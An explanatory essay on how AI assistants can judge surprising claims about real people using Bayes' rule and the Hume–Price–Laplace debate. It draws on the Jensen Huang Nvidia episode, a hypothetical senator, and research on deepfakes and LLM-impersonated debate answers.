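# Out-of-character claims about real people and how AI assistants should weigh them

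## What is an out-of-character claim, and why must an assistant judge one?

An out-of-character claim is a report that a real person said or did something at odds with their known record. Many people now ask an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language, about such reports, for example whether a minister really made a remark or a singer has retired. The assistant usually has some information about the person from its training, and the report conflicts with it. Somebody may have invented the report, or the person may have done something new.

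Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 is a true case that sounds invented. On 12 November, Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that run AI systems, announced that Huang, who had led the company for 33 years, had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. The board appointed the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive, named Harvey Jones as its first chair, and began a search for a permanent successor. Five days later Huang publicly offered to return, and the board refused. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Jones as saying on that day's earnings call that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Bond and Ruwitch (2026) also reported the refusal for the American broadcaster NPR, in *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate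 Jensen Huang*.

On 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben (2026) reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* that President Trump endorsed the decision. The episode had lasted eleven days, and the vote came only six days after the chair's refusal. Before the vote, there had been signs that he might return, since Trump had said he would not mind it and a petition for it was gathering signatures, but the latest official position was that he would not.

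Fakes were circulating at the same time. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang built the AI meme machine. Now it's turning on him*, described AI-generated clips of Huang, many of them open parody, that had drawn millions of views. Hany Farid, who studies digital manipulation at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mollman that anyone with a text prompt can now make a convincing fake video, which used to be slow and difficult. X users also shared a forged letter in which senior Nvidia executives threatened to resign together and join Elon Musk's SpaceX unless Huang returned. According to the Korean news report *"젠슨 황 복귀 안 하면 집단 사직"⋯엔비디아 임원 서한은 '가짜'* (Kim, 2026), the forger had taken the protest letter that OpenAI staff sent their board in November 2023, after it dismissed Sam Altman, and changed the names.

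### Four kinds of claim

An out-of-character claim can be a surprising quote, like the forged letter, which attributed words to several people at once. A quote may be invented, but it may also be real words attributed to the wrong speaker, words cut from a sentence that meant the opposite, or a reporter's paraphrase that gained quotation marks as it was repeated online. The way to check a quote is to find a recording, a transcript or the original post, if one exists.

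A surprising act, such as a vote, a donation or a resignation, tends to leave evidence with other people. A parliament records votes and a listed company has to tell its shareholders who runs it, so an assistant often has a specific source to check.

Other surprising events happen to a person, such as an arrest, a dismissal or a prize. The person's character is a poor guide to these, because other people or chance decide them. Huang's reinstatement is an example. Nothing in his 33 years at Nvidia would help much in predicting it. A better guide would be how boards behave after they lose a founder whom investors want back. OpenAI's crisis was a precedent, since Altman was chief executive again within days.

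The choice of verb can determine whether a claim describes something a person did or something that happened to them. Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned, while Yildirim (2026), in *Jensen Huang Is No Longer the Trillion Dollar Man*, wrote that the board had unanimously ousted him. These are separate claims, and an assistant can be right about one and wrong about the other.

The last kind is the reversal of a long-held position. A change of position here means a real shift in what a person publicly supports, not a misquotation or a fabrication. The person's record seems to affect the answer most in this kind of case, and an invented example will test how much it should.

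Imagine a senator who has opposed nuclear power for twenty years. The senator has voted against money for reactors, spoken at rallies outside power stations and written newspaper columns about radioactive waste. A user pastes a social media post into an assistant in which the senator tells an audience that the country cannot do without new reactors. The post has no link or date, and the user wants to know whether it is real.

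That post could have originated in several ways. The senator may have reconsidered over the winter and said so at a town hall, or an opponent's staff may have made the line up. Somebody may have trimmed the opening words "the industry will tell you that" from a real quote. Or a satirical site may have run the quote as a joke, and the satire label was lost after a few reposts. The post also contains two claims, that the senator said these words and that the senator now holds this position, and one can be true without the other. The senator may have changed sides without ever saying those words, or may have said them while reading out a constituent's letter.

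### Did it happen, can the assistant confirm it, and does it fit?

These are separate questions, and much bad judgement comes from answering one in place of another. The senator either said the words or didn't, regardless of what the assistant knows. Whether the assistant can confirm them depends on the evidence it can reach at that moment, so the answer may change if someone turns on web search. To judge whether the words fit the senator, the assistant has to compare the report with the senator's record.

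Huang's reinstatement was real, and anyone who could open Nvidia's press release could confirm it in a minute, but a model without web access could not. It fitted badly with what the chair had told investors the week before. No executive had signed the forged letter, yet it fitted the circumstances rather well. Discontent inside Nvidia seems to have been real, since Kim cites a report of some 1,600 comments beneath posts defending Huang on an internal message board, and OpenAI's staff had once sent a similar letter. A reader who judged both claims only by how well they fitted the circumstances could easily have believed the forgery and dismissed the reinstatement.

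Consistency-based scepticism means doubting a report because it does not fit what one already believes about the person. It is a reasonable place to start, but it does not prove that the report is false. If a quote does not sound like the senator it is attributed to, an assistant can say so, but calling the quote fabricated accuses somebody of making it up, and that accusation needs its own evidence. In the case of the Nvidia letter, that evidence existed because the copy could be compared with the 2023 original.

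An assistant that cannot confirm a claim may too readily conclude that it is false. Finding nothing is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the search would have found something if the claim were true. News sites would report the return of Nvidia's chief executive within the hour, so an up-to-date search that found no trace of it would be strong evidence against it. A senator's remark at a county meeting might appear in one local paper or none, so finding nothing would be much weaker evidence.

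### Where the verdict comes from

AI assistants run on language models, which learn by predicting text across a vast collection of documents. Model memory is what a model can state from that training alone, without reading a source. This memory is usually strongest on matters that many documents repeat, which for a famous person means the established record. It is also limited by the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model's training data contain little or nothing.

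Suppose a model has a training cutoff in the summer of 2026 and cannot search. If a user had asked it on 18 November whether Huang had left Nvidia, it would probably have answered, wrongly, that he had not. On 24 November it would have named Huang as chief executive and been right by luck. If the user had then asked whether the board had really brought Huang back, the model might well have replied that he never left. It would have been right about who ran the company but wrong about the report. Several chatbots made a more serious mistake of this type when they denied that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

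Many assistants can search the web, but the model or the software around it first has to decide whether to search. If the trigger is the model's own uncertainty, it may miss questions where a search matters, such as one about a man who has run one company for 33 years, because the answer looks settled from memory. Better triggers for such a question would be the time since the model's training cutoff and the user's own surprise.

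The remaining ingredient is supplied text, meaning a document, search result or user's message that the model reads before it answers. The senator post is one example. Supplied text can fill gaps in the model's memory, but it can also mislead. A search in the first minutes after Nvidia's announcement could easily have returned the stories of 17 November. The Straits Times had written that the board's refusal put the question to rest "for now", and an assistant that overlooked the date and those two words would have cited a reputable newspaper against a true claim. A search on the executives' threat to resign could just as easily have returned twenty reposts of the forgery, which together would be no more evidence than a single copy.

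### Two errors, and who pays for them

False rejection means calling a true claim false or fabricated. False acceptance means treating a false claim as true.

A false rejection usually harms the user first. Yildirim reports that Nvidia's shares closed up more than 30% on the day Huang came back, adding about $1 trillion to the company's value, and fell 5.86% the next day, erasing more than $230 billion. A shareholder whose assistant had called the return a hoax would have been making decisions based on false information during those swings. A false rejection also harms other people, such as a reporter who got the story right but looks like a liar. If the senator really has changed sides, voters go on judging a position the senator no longer holds, and the senator may find it hard to convince anyone of the change.

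When an assistant accepts a false report, the first person harmed is often the one the report is about. The forged letter made Nvidia's chief scientist and its chief technology officer, among others, appear to be threatening their own employer. Users who believe a fake may act on it or pass it on, and if an assistant repeats it, some readers will take that as independent confirmation.

An assistant can avoid either error entirely by always making the other. If it rejects every surprising report, it will never accept a fake one, but it will be useless when something surprising does happen. Always replying "I cannot confirm this" technically avoids both errors but tells the user nothing. The relative harm of the two errors also depends on the claim. Wrongly accepting a report that someone committed a crime, for example, is much worse than wrongly accepting one about their taste in music.

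### Weighing a surprising report

Probability theory has a standard way of combining what one believed beforehand with a new report. It is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In that form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

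The prior is the probability given to the claim before the report is taken into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. With C for the claim and R for the report, the same rule in symbols is:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

Suppose an office lift breaks down on one working day in twenty. That figure is a base rate, meaning how often something happens in the relevant group of cases, and it gives prior odds of 1 to 19 that the lift is broken this morning. A colleague then says that it is broken. This colleague would say so eight times in ten when the lift is broken and, through some mix-up, once in a hundred when it works. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.01, or 80. The posterior odds are therefore 80 to 19, so the remark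 raises the probability that the lift is broken from 5% to about 81%.

If the same remark comes from an office joker who announces a broken lift on 20 of every 100 days when the lift is working, the likelihood ratio drops to 4, the posterior odds to 4 to 19, and the probability that the lift is broken to about 17%. The lift's history is the same in both cases, so the drop is due entirely to the change of speaker.

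The senator's twenty years of opposition make the prior low. The likelihood ratio is how much more likely a post like this one would be to appear if the senator had spoken the words than if nobody had. For an unlinked post of unknown origin, that ratio may be modest. For a transcript on the senator's own website, it would be very large, because the senator's office has little reason to publish a speech the senator never gave. An assistant that answers "fabricated" based on the record alone has used the prior but ignored the likelihood ratio.

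The result is a probability, and readers can tell whether an assistant's probabilities deserve trust only by checking many answers. Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often its statements are true. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance are true.

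## How much should surprise count against a report?

The best-known answer comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked in *Of Miracles* (1748) when anybody should believe a witness who reports a miracle, meaning a violation of the laws of nature. Hume wrote before Bayes' rule was published in 1763, so he had no formula and described the problem as a conflict between two kinds of experience. People learn from experience that witnesses usually tell the truth, and they also learn how the world usually behaves. The two conflict when a witness reports something that hardly ever happens. Hume held that the testimony then loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is, and he cited a Roman proverb about stories too strange to believe even from Cato, a statesman famous for his honesty.

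### Hume's maxim and the returning queen

Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. If someone told him they had seen a dead man come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that the person was lying or mistaken, or that it had really happened, and he would reject whichever was the greater miracle.

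In his most vivid example, Hume imagines that all the historians of England agree that Elizabeth I died on 1 January 1600 (she really died in 1603). In their account, her physicians and the whole court saw her before and after her death, and parliament proclaimed her successor. A month after her burial she reappeared, took back the throne and governed for three more years. Hume wrote that so many odd circumstances would surprise him, but he would not have the least inclination to believe in the miracle. If someone objected that nobody could have carried off such a deception, and that the queen had little to gain from it, he would answer that "the knavery and folly of men" are common enough to explain almost anything.

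Hume would still have accepted the public events that followed the supposed death, and denied only that the death was real. An assistant can usefully separate the parts of an out-of-character claim in the same way. It can accept that a clip of a senator exists and that thousands of people have shared it, and still doubt that the senator spoke the words.

Hume also allowed that testimony could establish some astonishing events. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days, and travellers everywhere brought home the same tradition, he thought philosophers ought to accept it and look for the cause. Claims about public figures are far less strange, since a senator changing sides or a board taking back its chief executive would not break a law of nature. Such events are at most what Hume called marvellous, so the relevant part of his argument is the general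 principle that a report loses credit as the event becomes more unusual.

### Price's newspaper

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician who had Bayes's essay published, attacked that general argument in *Four Dissertations* (1767). *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), by the philosopher of science John Earman, reprints Price's reply and a later chapter by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that corrects it.

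Price began with the example of an ordinary newspaper, which mostly prints uncommon events. Suppose a paper is right two times in three and carries nine such stories, about things like a person alive in their hundredth year, a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. A reader who followed Hume's maxim would reject all nine because each event is rarer than a newspaper error, even though six of the stories are true.

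A lottery is a sharper example of the same point. In a lottery of 50,000 tickets, the odds against drawing the tickets in any particular order are enormous, yet Price pointed out that the most ordinary testimony about the order is enough to convince people. A single winning number has a prior of only 1 in 50,000, and newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than that, but people still believe the printed result. In a letter quoted by Earman, Hume told Price that his reply was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

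Price thought surprise was relevant. He noticed that people would readily believe that ticket 1,500 was drawn first but would hesitate if they heard it was ticket 1, though both are equally likely. He explained the hesitation with a wager, using the idea now called the likelihood ratio. If a group has bet on whether a particular number will be drawn first, they will doubt a report that it was from someone who knows about the bet, but believe the same report from a stranger who doesn't, because the stranger had hardly any reason to name that number unless it had been drawn.

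Price then went too far, arguing that if a witness has no motive to deceive and is wrong one time in ten, the report makes the odds nine to one that the event happened, however improbable it was beforehand. He applied this to a witness who reports that somebody reached into a heap in the dark and took out a black ball. By his account, the report is equally credible whether the heap has 33 black balls in a hundred, or ten, or one.

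### Laplace's two urns

Laplace showed in 1814 that Price's principle is right about lotteries but wrong about the black ball. He compared two urns, each with a witness who is right nine times in ten.

The first urn contains 1,000 numbered tickets. Somebody draws one, and the witness announces number 79. The witness may have correctly reported that 79 was drawn, which has a probability of 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. Otherwise, another number was drawn and the witness mistakenly named 79 out of the 999 wrong numbers, which has a probability of 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000. A correct report of 79 is nine times as probable as a mistaken one, so the report is 90% credible.

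The second urn contains 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness announces that the white ball came out. The probability that the white ball was drawn and correctly reported is again 9 in 10,000. But a witness who misreports a black ball can only say it was white, so the probability of a false report of white is 999/1,000 × 1/10, or 999 in 10,000. The report of a white ball is therefore true only 9 times in 1,008, or about 0.9% of the time.

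| | Ticket 79 of 1,000 | One white ball among 999 black |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of this report if the claim is true | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Chance of this report if the claim is false | 1 in 9,990 | 1 in 10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8,991 | 9 |
| Posterior | 90% | 0.9% |

The prior and the witness are the same in both columns. In the first urn the witness's errors spread over 999 alternatives, so hardly any of them land on ticket 79. In the second urn every error about a black ball lands on white. If r is the chance that the witness is right, and k is the number of wrong answers that a mistaken witness might give, all equally likely, then:

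likelihood ratio = r ÷ [(1 − r) / k] = k × r / (1 − r)

For Laplace's witness this comes to 9k. In a lottery, k grows with the number of tickets and exactly offsets the falling prior, so the report is 90% likely to be true whether there are a thousand tickets or a million. With two colours, k stays at 1 and doesn't offset the falling prior. If the urn held a million balls and only one was white, a report that the white ball was drawn would be true about nine times in a million.

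Price's own example counts against his view because the balls in his heap are of two colours. Under Laplace's method, a report of a black ball is about 82% credible when 33 in every hundred balls are black, 50% when ten are, and 8% when one is.

Laplace also gave the witness at the lottery a motive. Suppose the witness has a stake in number 79 and, when lying, would name it one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The credibility of a report that 79 was drawn then falls from 90% to 7.5%. The tickets and the witness's general rate of error haven't changed, but far more of the false reports now name 79.

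Surprise can therefore count against a report in two ways. It always lowers the prior, but it lowers the likelihood ratio only if people are especially likely to invent the surprising claim or arrive at it by mistake. Hume noticed this tendency in gossip about marriages. He wrote that two young people of similar rank could not meet twice before the whole neighbourhood had joined them together. Such a match is not improbable, but sensible people wait for confirmation because neighbours enjoy the story so much that they tell it whether or not it is true.

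### Which urn does a claim about a person resemble?

It can resemble either, and the answer depends on how a false version of the claim would have come about.

Suppose a reporter covering the anti-nuclear senator's speech mishears a passage. The garbled version could be any of thousands of sentences, most of them dull, so it is unlikely to be a clear call for new reactors. Misreading a lottery ticket is similar, because the mistake could produce any of many numbers. When errors are of this kind, a surprising report keeps most of its credibility.

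Other errors reverse the senator's position, such as when the reporter drops a "not" or cuts the opening words that attribute the view to the nuclear industry. Any error also does this when a question has only two answers. If a database records whether each senator supports or opposes new reactors, a wrong entry for this senator can only be the opposite of the senator's real position. A surprising entry in such a database therefore deserves much more suspicion than a surprising sentence in a transcript, even if the people who compile the two are equally careful.

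Somebody who invents a quote is more like the witness with a stake in number 79. The inventor has a reason to choose a senator's reversal on nuclear power over a remark about road signs, because the reversal will spread further (though inventors may also prefer lines that sound like their target). Details such as the date, the town and the name of the hall are hard to get right by accident when the reporter is honest, but they are a poor safeguard here because an inventor can easily make them up.

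Earman reaches a similar view about miracles. He considers a report that a man walked across a lake. If the only alternative is an empty lake, the case resembles the urn with two colours. If the alternatives include other sights, such as a man hanging by hidden wires from a balloon, the case moves closer to the lottery. He concludes that no uniform answer is possible because the answer depends on the details. A general argument probably can't go further than this, but it is enough to rule out a fixed discount for strangeness, since two claims with the same prior can deserve very different treatment.

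### The senator in numbers

Suppose the prior probability that the senator called for new reactors is 1 in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. This number and the likelihood ratios that follow are illustrative. A real prior would have to be based on how often politicians with such records change position.

An anonymous web page carries the quote. Suppose that such a page would carry it 30% of the time if the senator had said it, and 1% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is 30:

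1/199 × 30 = 30/199, which is a probability of about 13%

Now suppose that an established news outlet carries it instead. It would run the story 60% of the time if the senator had said the words and, because it checks quotes and has a reputation to lose, only once in 10,000 cases if not. The likelihood ratio is 6,000:

1/199 × 6,000 = 6,000/199, which is a probability of about 97%

The anonymous page is evidence because it raises the probability that the quote is real from 0.5% to 13%, but the quote is still probably false. If the established outlet reports it, the quote is very probably real, even though the senator's record is the same.

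People often summarize the lesson of Hume's essay as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Earman dismisses this as a platitude that everyone in the eighteenth-century debate already accepted. It is more useful with numbers. If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 200, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 199 raises it to even odds, and a ratio of about 3,800 raises it to 95%. An anonymous page is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, but a newspaper with a careful news desk may well do so every day.

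The calculation's weak point is the outlet's rate of false stories, which is very small and hard to know. If the outlet ran such a story falsely once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 10,000, the ratio would drop to 600 and the probability to 75%. A second outlet would help only to the extent it had done its own reporting.

### Why "right 99% of the time" is the wrong number

It is a mistake to use an outlet's general reputation as the likelihood ratio. If 99% of its stories are true, this method would treat its report as favouring the claim by 99 to 1. For the senator, that gives odds of 99 to 199, or a probability of about 33%, and the assistant would conclude that a careful newspaper had probably published a false quote.

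The trouble is that 99% describes the stories the outlet published. The likelihood ratio needs something else, which is how often the outlet would publish this story if the senator had never said the words. Nearly always it would publish nothing about the matter. Counting cases makes the difference clear. Take 200,000 cases like the senator's, with the illustrative numbers above:

- In 1,000 of them the politician really said the surprising thing, and the outlet reports 600.
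- In the other 199,000 nobody said it, and the outlet wrongly reports about 20.

That makes 620 stories, of which 600, or 97%, are true. A ratio of 99 would be correct for a witness who was wrong one time in a hundred and had to answer yes or no in every case, just as Laplace's ball-watcher has to name a colour after every draw. Such a witness would make 1,990 false reports in the 199,000 cases where nothing happened. An outlet can stay silent, and its silence in those cases is a large part of why its reports are useful.

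The shortcut also counts the surprise twice. An outlet's record of true stories already includes stories that were improbable beforehand, which was Price's point about the newspaper, so multiplying that record by a low prior counts the improbability again. The second half of Hume's maxim has a similar fault. Hume wrote that even when the testimony outweighs the improbability of the event, one should deduct the strength of the weaker side and keep only what remains. Earman objects that the weighing has already been done by then, and calls the further deduction illicit double counting. An assistant would make the same mistake if it arrived at 97% and then lowered its answer because the quote was so unlike the senator.

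Most of an outlet's stories are about ordinary events, and its record on those is weak evidence of its accuracy on astonishing ones, so it would also be a mistake to treat the 99% as the probability that the story is true. If the senator's prior were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 200, a report from the same outlet, with the same ratio of 6,000, would raise the claim's probability to only about 23%.

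### Whately's Napoleon

In *Historic Doubts Relative To Napoleon Buonaparte* (1819), the English clergyman Richard Whately pretended to doubt that Napoleon existed, though Napoleon was then a prisoner on St Helena. The pamphlet is a satire on Hume that tests his kind of doubt on a real public career.

Whately first tells the story as a sceptic would hear it. An obscure Corsican rises through the French army, abandons his troops in Egypt and returns home to take over the government. As emperor he enters the capitals of Europe and installs and deposes kings. He loses one huge army in Russia, raises another and loses it at Leipzig, and his enemies banish him to Elba. About nine months later he comes back with 600 men, and France restores him without a struggle, but he loses power again at Waterloo.

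Whately then examines the newspapers, where most people in Britain got the story. He asks whether they could get correct information, whether they stood to gain from spreading falsehoods, and whether they agreed with one another. They do badly on all three. More than three-quarters of their foreign and domestic news came from other journals, he writes, and the rest from private correspondents whom no reader could identify. Astonishing stories sold papers, and every political party could use Napoleon to frighten people into paying their taxes. The accounts differed even on whether he had led the famous charge over the bridge at Lodi or stayed in the rear. A peasant named Lacoste had made a fortune by telling visitors what Napoleon said and did at Waterloo, and some people suspected that Lacoste had never been near him.

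Whately's sceptic asks good questions, and the facts behind them are often fair, but the conclusion is absurd for reasons that Bayes' rule can identify. The sceptic doubts Napoleon's career because the whole of it is improbable, but any life told in enough detail is improbable in that way, just as any particular order of lottery tickets is. Having decided that the story is incredible, the sceptic accepts almost any account of how it could be false, even that rival newspapers and parties might all have kept up the same imaginary emperor for years without any formal agreement. The prior for that explanation should be far lower than the prior for a successful general who seizes power.

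A defender of Hume can answer that Napoleon's career was marvellous, not miraculous, so the argument against miracles never applied to it. This is a fair defence of Hume on religion, but it does not help anyone who applies Humean doubt to claims about politicians, because those claims, like Napoleon's career, involve nothing miraculous. Whately's real charge was inconsistency. He wrote in his preface that someone who rejected the same evidence in every matter would merely be silly, but someone who is moved by an objection in one case and would laugh at it in another is showing prejudice.

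That charge also applies to using a person's record. In a footnote, Price quotes William Adams, another critic of Hume, as saying that most of what people call experience is really the report of others. An assistant knows of the senator's twenty years of opposition from newspapers, transcripts and speeches that somebody wrote down. If it trusts those sources for the record, it needs a reason to distrust the same kind of source when one reports a change.

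### The modern dispute over Hume

Philosophers still disagree about how much of Hume's argument survives. Earman thinks almost none of it does. His best argument concerns the maxim itself. Hume's witness has already spoken, so the probabilities to compare are those that hold after the testimony. To call the falsehood of the testimony "more miraculous" than the event then means only that the event is now more likely than not:

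P(event | testimony) > P(no event | testimony)

On this reading the maxim is true but empty, since it amounts to advice to believe a miracle when the evidence has made it probable, with no method for working out whether it has. George Campbell had made the same complaint in 1762, calling the maxim a most certain truth and the least significant ever stated with such solemnity.

Peter Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, described Earman's book as an "abusive and merciless attack". He gave a fuller answer in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025), which argues that the empty reading cannot be what Hume meant, because Hume was plainly trying to give a method. One estimates the strength of the testimony and the improbability of the event separately, then compares them. This method has content, and it gives the right answer for yes-or-no questions. Millican's example is a test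 for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If the test is wrong, say, once in a thousand times, then among a billion people it will find nearly all of the 1,000 who have the condition and also flag about a million who do not. A positive result is therefore almost certainly false. It is more likely true than false exactly when the condition is more common than the test's errors, as Hume's maxim implies. Most people get such problems wrong because they ignore the base rate, and Millican credits Hume with spotting this mistake long before it had a name.

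But Millican agrees with the critics that Hume's maxim fails when there are several ways to be wrong. He imagines a daily prize draw with four outcomes, each much rarer than the one before, and a newspaper that makes errors at the same rate whatever the outcome and spreads them evenly over the other three. If each outcome is 100 times rarer than the last and the paper is right 97% of the time, a report of the most common outcome is almost certainly true, a report of the second is about 49% credible, and a report of the third about 1%. The second result conflicts with Hume's maxim. The paper is wrong 3% of the time and the outcome happens only about 1% of the time, so the maxim implies that the report's credibility should be well below 50%. Millican traces the error to the assumption that a given kind of testimony is equally reliable whatever event it reports. He points out that Price, who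 also objected to Hume, made the same assumption.

Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel, both writing in 1991, offered a reading that does better. Millican (1993), in *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles*, discussed Sobel's version, which treats the maxim as a theorem about probabilities. The comparison is between the prior probability of the event and the prior probability that the witness would give this particular testimony falsely:

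P(event) > P(no event and this testimony)

This test gives the right answer for both of Laplace's urns. For ticket 79, the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a false report of that number is 1 in 10,000, so the report passes. For the white ball, the prior is the same but the chance of a false report is nearly 1 in 10, so the report fails. The test also gives the right answer for the senator's two sources. The prior of 0.5% is smaller than the roughly 1% chance of a false quote on the anonymous page, so that report fails. It is much larger than the 0.01% chance of a false quote in the established outlet, so that report passes.

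Earman concedes that this is closer to correct, and that any report which makes an event more likely than not must pass the test. He objects that a report can pass and still probably be false when it would be unlikely to appear even if the claim were true. Suppose that an obscure site publishes a private email in which the senator endorses reactors. If the email were real, the site would have perhaps a 1 in 50 chance of obtaining it, and if there were no such email, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing one. The quote passes, since its prior probability of 0.5% is more than the 0.1% chance of invention, but the likelihood ratio is only 20 and the probability that the quote is real is about 9%. An assistant can therefore use the Gillies and Sobel comparison to reject weak reports quickly, but it needs the full likelihood ratio to decide whether to accept a report.

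Earman's other main objection is that Hume wrote in places as if uniform experience amounts to a full proof, which would give any exception a prior probability of zero. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Earman's counterexample is that physicists still spend money looking for proton decay, though nobody has ever seen it despite observing enormous numbers of protons. The search would make no sense if they were certain of the result. An assistant that reasons "this senator would never say that" makes the same error, because even a recording on the senator's own website could not change its answer.

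Hume himself described a case in which that kind of certainty is mistaken. An Indian prince who had never seen cold weather refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly and needed very strong testimony, since nothing in his experience resembled frost. Earman replies that the prince must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, so he had grounds for a prior that was low but not zero. Similarly, an assistant may have no record of this senator changing sides, but it will know of other politicians who did.

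## Is a quote that sounds like the person more likely to be real?

When two quotes come from the same source, the one that sounds more like the speaker is usually more likely to be real, because the speaker was more likely to say it in the first place. But people who make up quotes usually want them to sound right, so false quotes that sound like the speaker are common. An unsourced quote that sounds like the speaker therefore deserves less trust than it tends to get.

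The likelihood ratio for any quote depends heavily on how often a false report of exactly that kind would circulate, which depends on who makes up quotes and why.

### Imitations and invented confessions

Some fake quotes are written to sound like the person so that readers will accept them without checking. For the anti-nuclear senator, that means more lines about radioactive waste. Other fakes make the person confess or concede something useful to an opponent. A rival gains nothing from another speech against reactors but could gain a great deal if the senator appeared to admit that the whole campaign was a mistake.

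Fake quotes can be in character or out of character, and both kinds appear in deepfakes, videos that use AI to make someone appear to say something they never said. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of how people detect deepfakes, lists the clips it used. In one, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says that he controls billions of people's confidential data and thus owns their future. In others, Kim Kardashian says she likes making money by manipulating her fans, and Jeremy Corbyn, a former leader of Britain's Labour Party, supports his Conservative opponent Boris Johnson as prime minister. The list also includes in-character imitations, such as the football manager José Mourinho talking about football. Because researchers chose the clips, the list can't show which kind is more common.

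Imitations lower the likelihood ratio of in-character quotes but hardly affect that of other quotes, since somebody imitating the senator would almost never write a call for new reactors. If imitators made all the fakes, few fakes would resemble a surprising quote, and its likelihood ratio would offset much of its low prior, as in Price's lottery. Invented confessions have the opposite effect because they are concentrated on the few claims worth inventing, such as the senator's call for reactors, like the lies of Laplace's witness with a stake in number 79. An assistant should therefore ask who would gain from inventing a surprising quote. Neither an imitator nor an opponent would have much reason to invent a quote in which the senator unexpectedly praises the brass band of a rival's home town.

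Some fake quotes sound like the person and also help their opponents. Suppose a senator who wants to close nuclear reactors appears to say that the lights can go out for a year if that is what it takes. The quote exaggerates the senator's known position, and it would work well in an opponent's advertisement.

People may forge things that are hard to believe. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam, in which damaging fakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers realised the clips were fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. An opponent can apparently benefit from a fake that few people believe, and so has less reason to make it plausible.

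### Imitating the *Question Time* panel

The best evidence on imitations comes from Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. They selected 520 answers by 112 people from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. For each answer, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to impersonate the speaker and answer the same question in about 200 words and a conversational tone. Apart from these instructions, the model received only the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article.

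In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers on five-point scales. One scale measured authenticity, meaning how likely it was that the speaker had really given the answer in a debate. The participants did not know that AI had written some of the answers.

Participants who saw one answer at a time, with the speaker's name, rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. On the study's scale, 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means every difference points the same way. The gap was 0.55 for authenticity, 0.82 for relevance and 0.84 for coherence. Two other groups also rated the imitations as more authentic, but by a smaller margin. The gap was 0.28 among participants who saw the real and imitated answers side by side, and 0.25 among those who judged single answers and could read the speaker's short biography.

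The raters did not just accept everything. Some people in the third group saw real answers under the name of a different public figure. Those answers scored well below the same answers under the right name (by 0.39) and even further below the imitations (by 0.59).

Raters judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer, but this had little bearing on how authentic they seemed. The researchers examined 50 of the 255 differing pairs. In 13, the model took a different stance from the speaker, and in another 14, the model answered a question that the speaker had dodged. From this sample, they estimate that about 13% of all the imitations conveyed a different position from the speaker's. Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the University of Passau (2026) that this was the most troubling result, because it would let people spread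 false accounts of what a speaker believes.

The likelihood ratio for a quote that sounds like the person is how often real quotes sound right divided by how often fakes do. If the alternative is that someone else said it, the ratio is above 1, as the wrong-name answers show. If the alternative is a machine imitation, the experiment suggests a ratio of 1 or slightly less, so sounding right would be no evidence that the quote is real. GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current models, so imitations have probably become harder to catch since.

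The experiment has limits as a test of consistency. The raters did not suspect forgery, so they weren't looking for it. Steffen Herbold, who led the study, told 404 Media in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the comparison of coherence was "a bit unfair" because the panellists were speaking live. Some raters may have mistaken fluency for authenticity, though seven wrote afterwards that the very coherent answers had made them suspicious. The researchers also did not tell the model what position to take, so the results don't show whether the public would accept a fluent imitation of the senator calling for new reactors.

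An assistant may have more information about a politician's record than most viewers do, so it might catch some of the imitations that took the wrong side. It would have more trouble with the rest, because if it judges fit by how predictable a quote is from the record, a quote that another model wrote from the same record will probably pass easily. Style may be a better clue for now. The real speakers used phrases like "I think" far more often, while the imitations repeated more words from the question. Herbold and colleagues found that an existing detector told the two apart with 89% accuracy. But a forger could edit out these differences, and short quotes offer little style to examine.

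### Sayings that drift to famous names

A false quote can sound right even if nobody meant to deceive. People tend to credit famous authors with sayings by obscure ones, which the British quotation collector Nigel Rees called "Churchillian drift". For example, Mark Twain usually gets credit for the remark that a lie can travel halfway round the world while the truth is putting on its shoes, but nobody has found it in his writings, and Jonathan Swift had published a similar thought by 1710.

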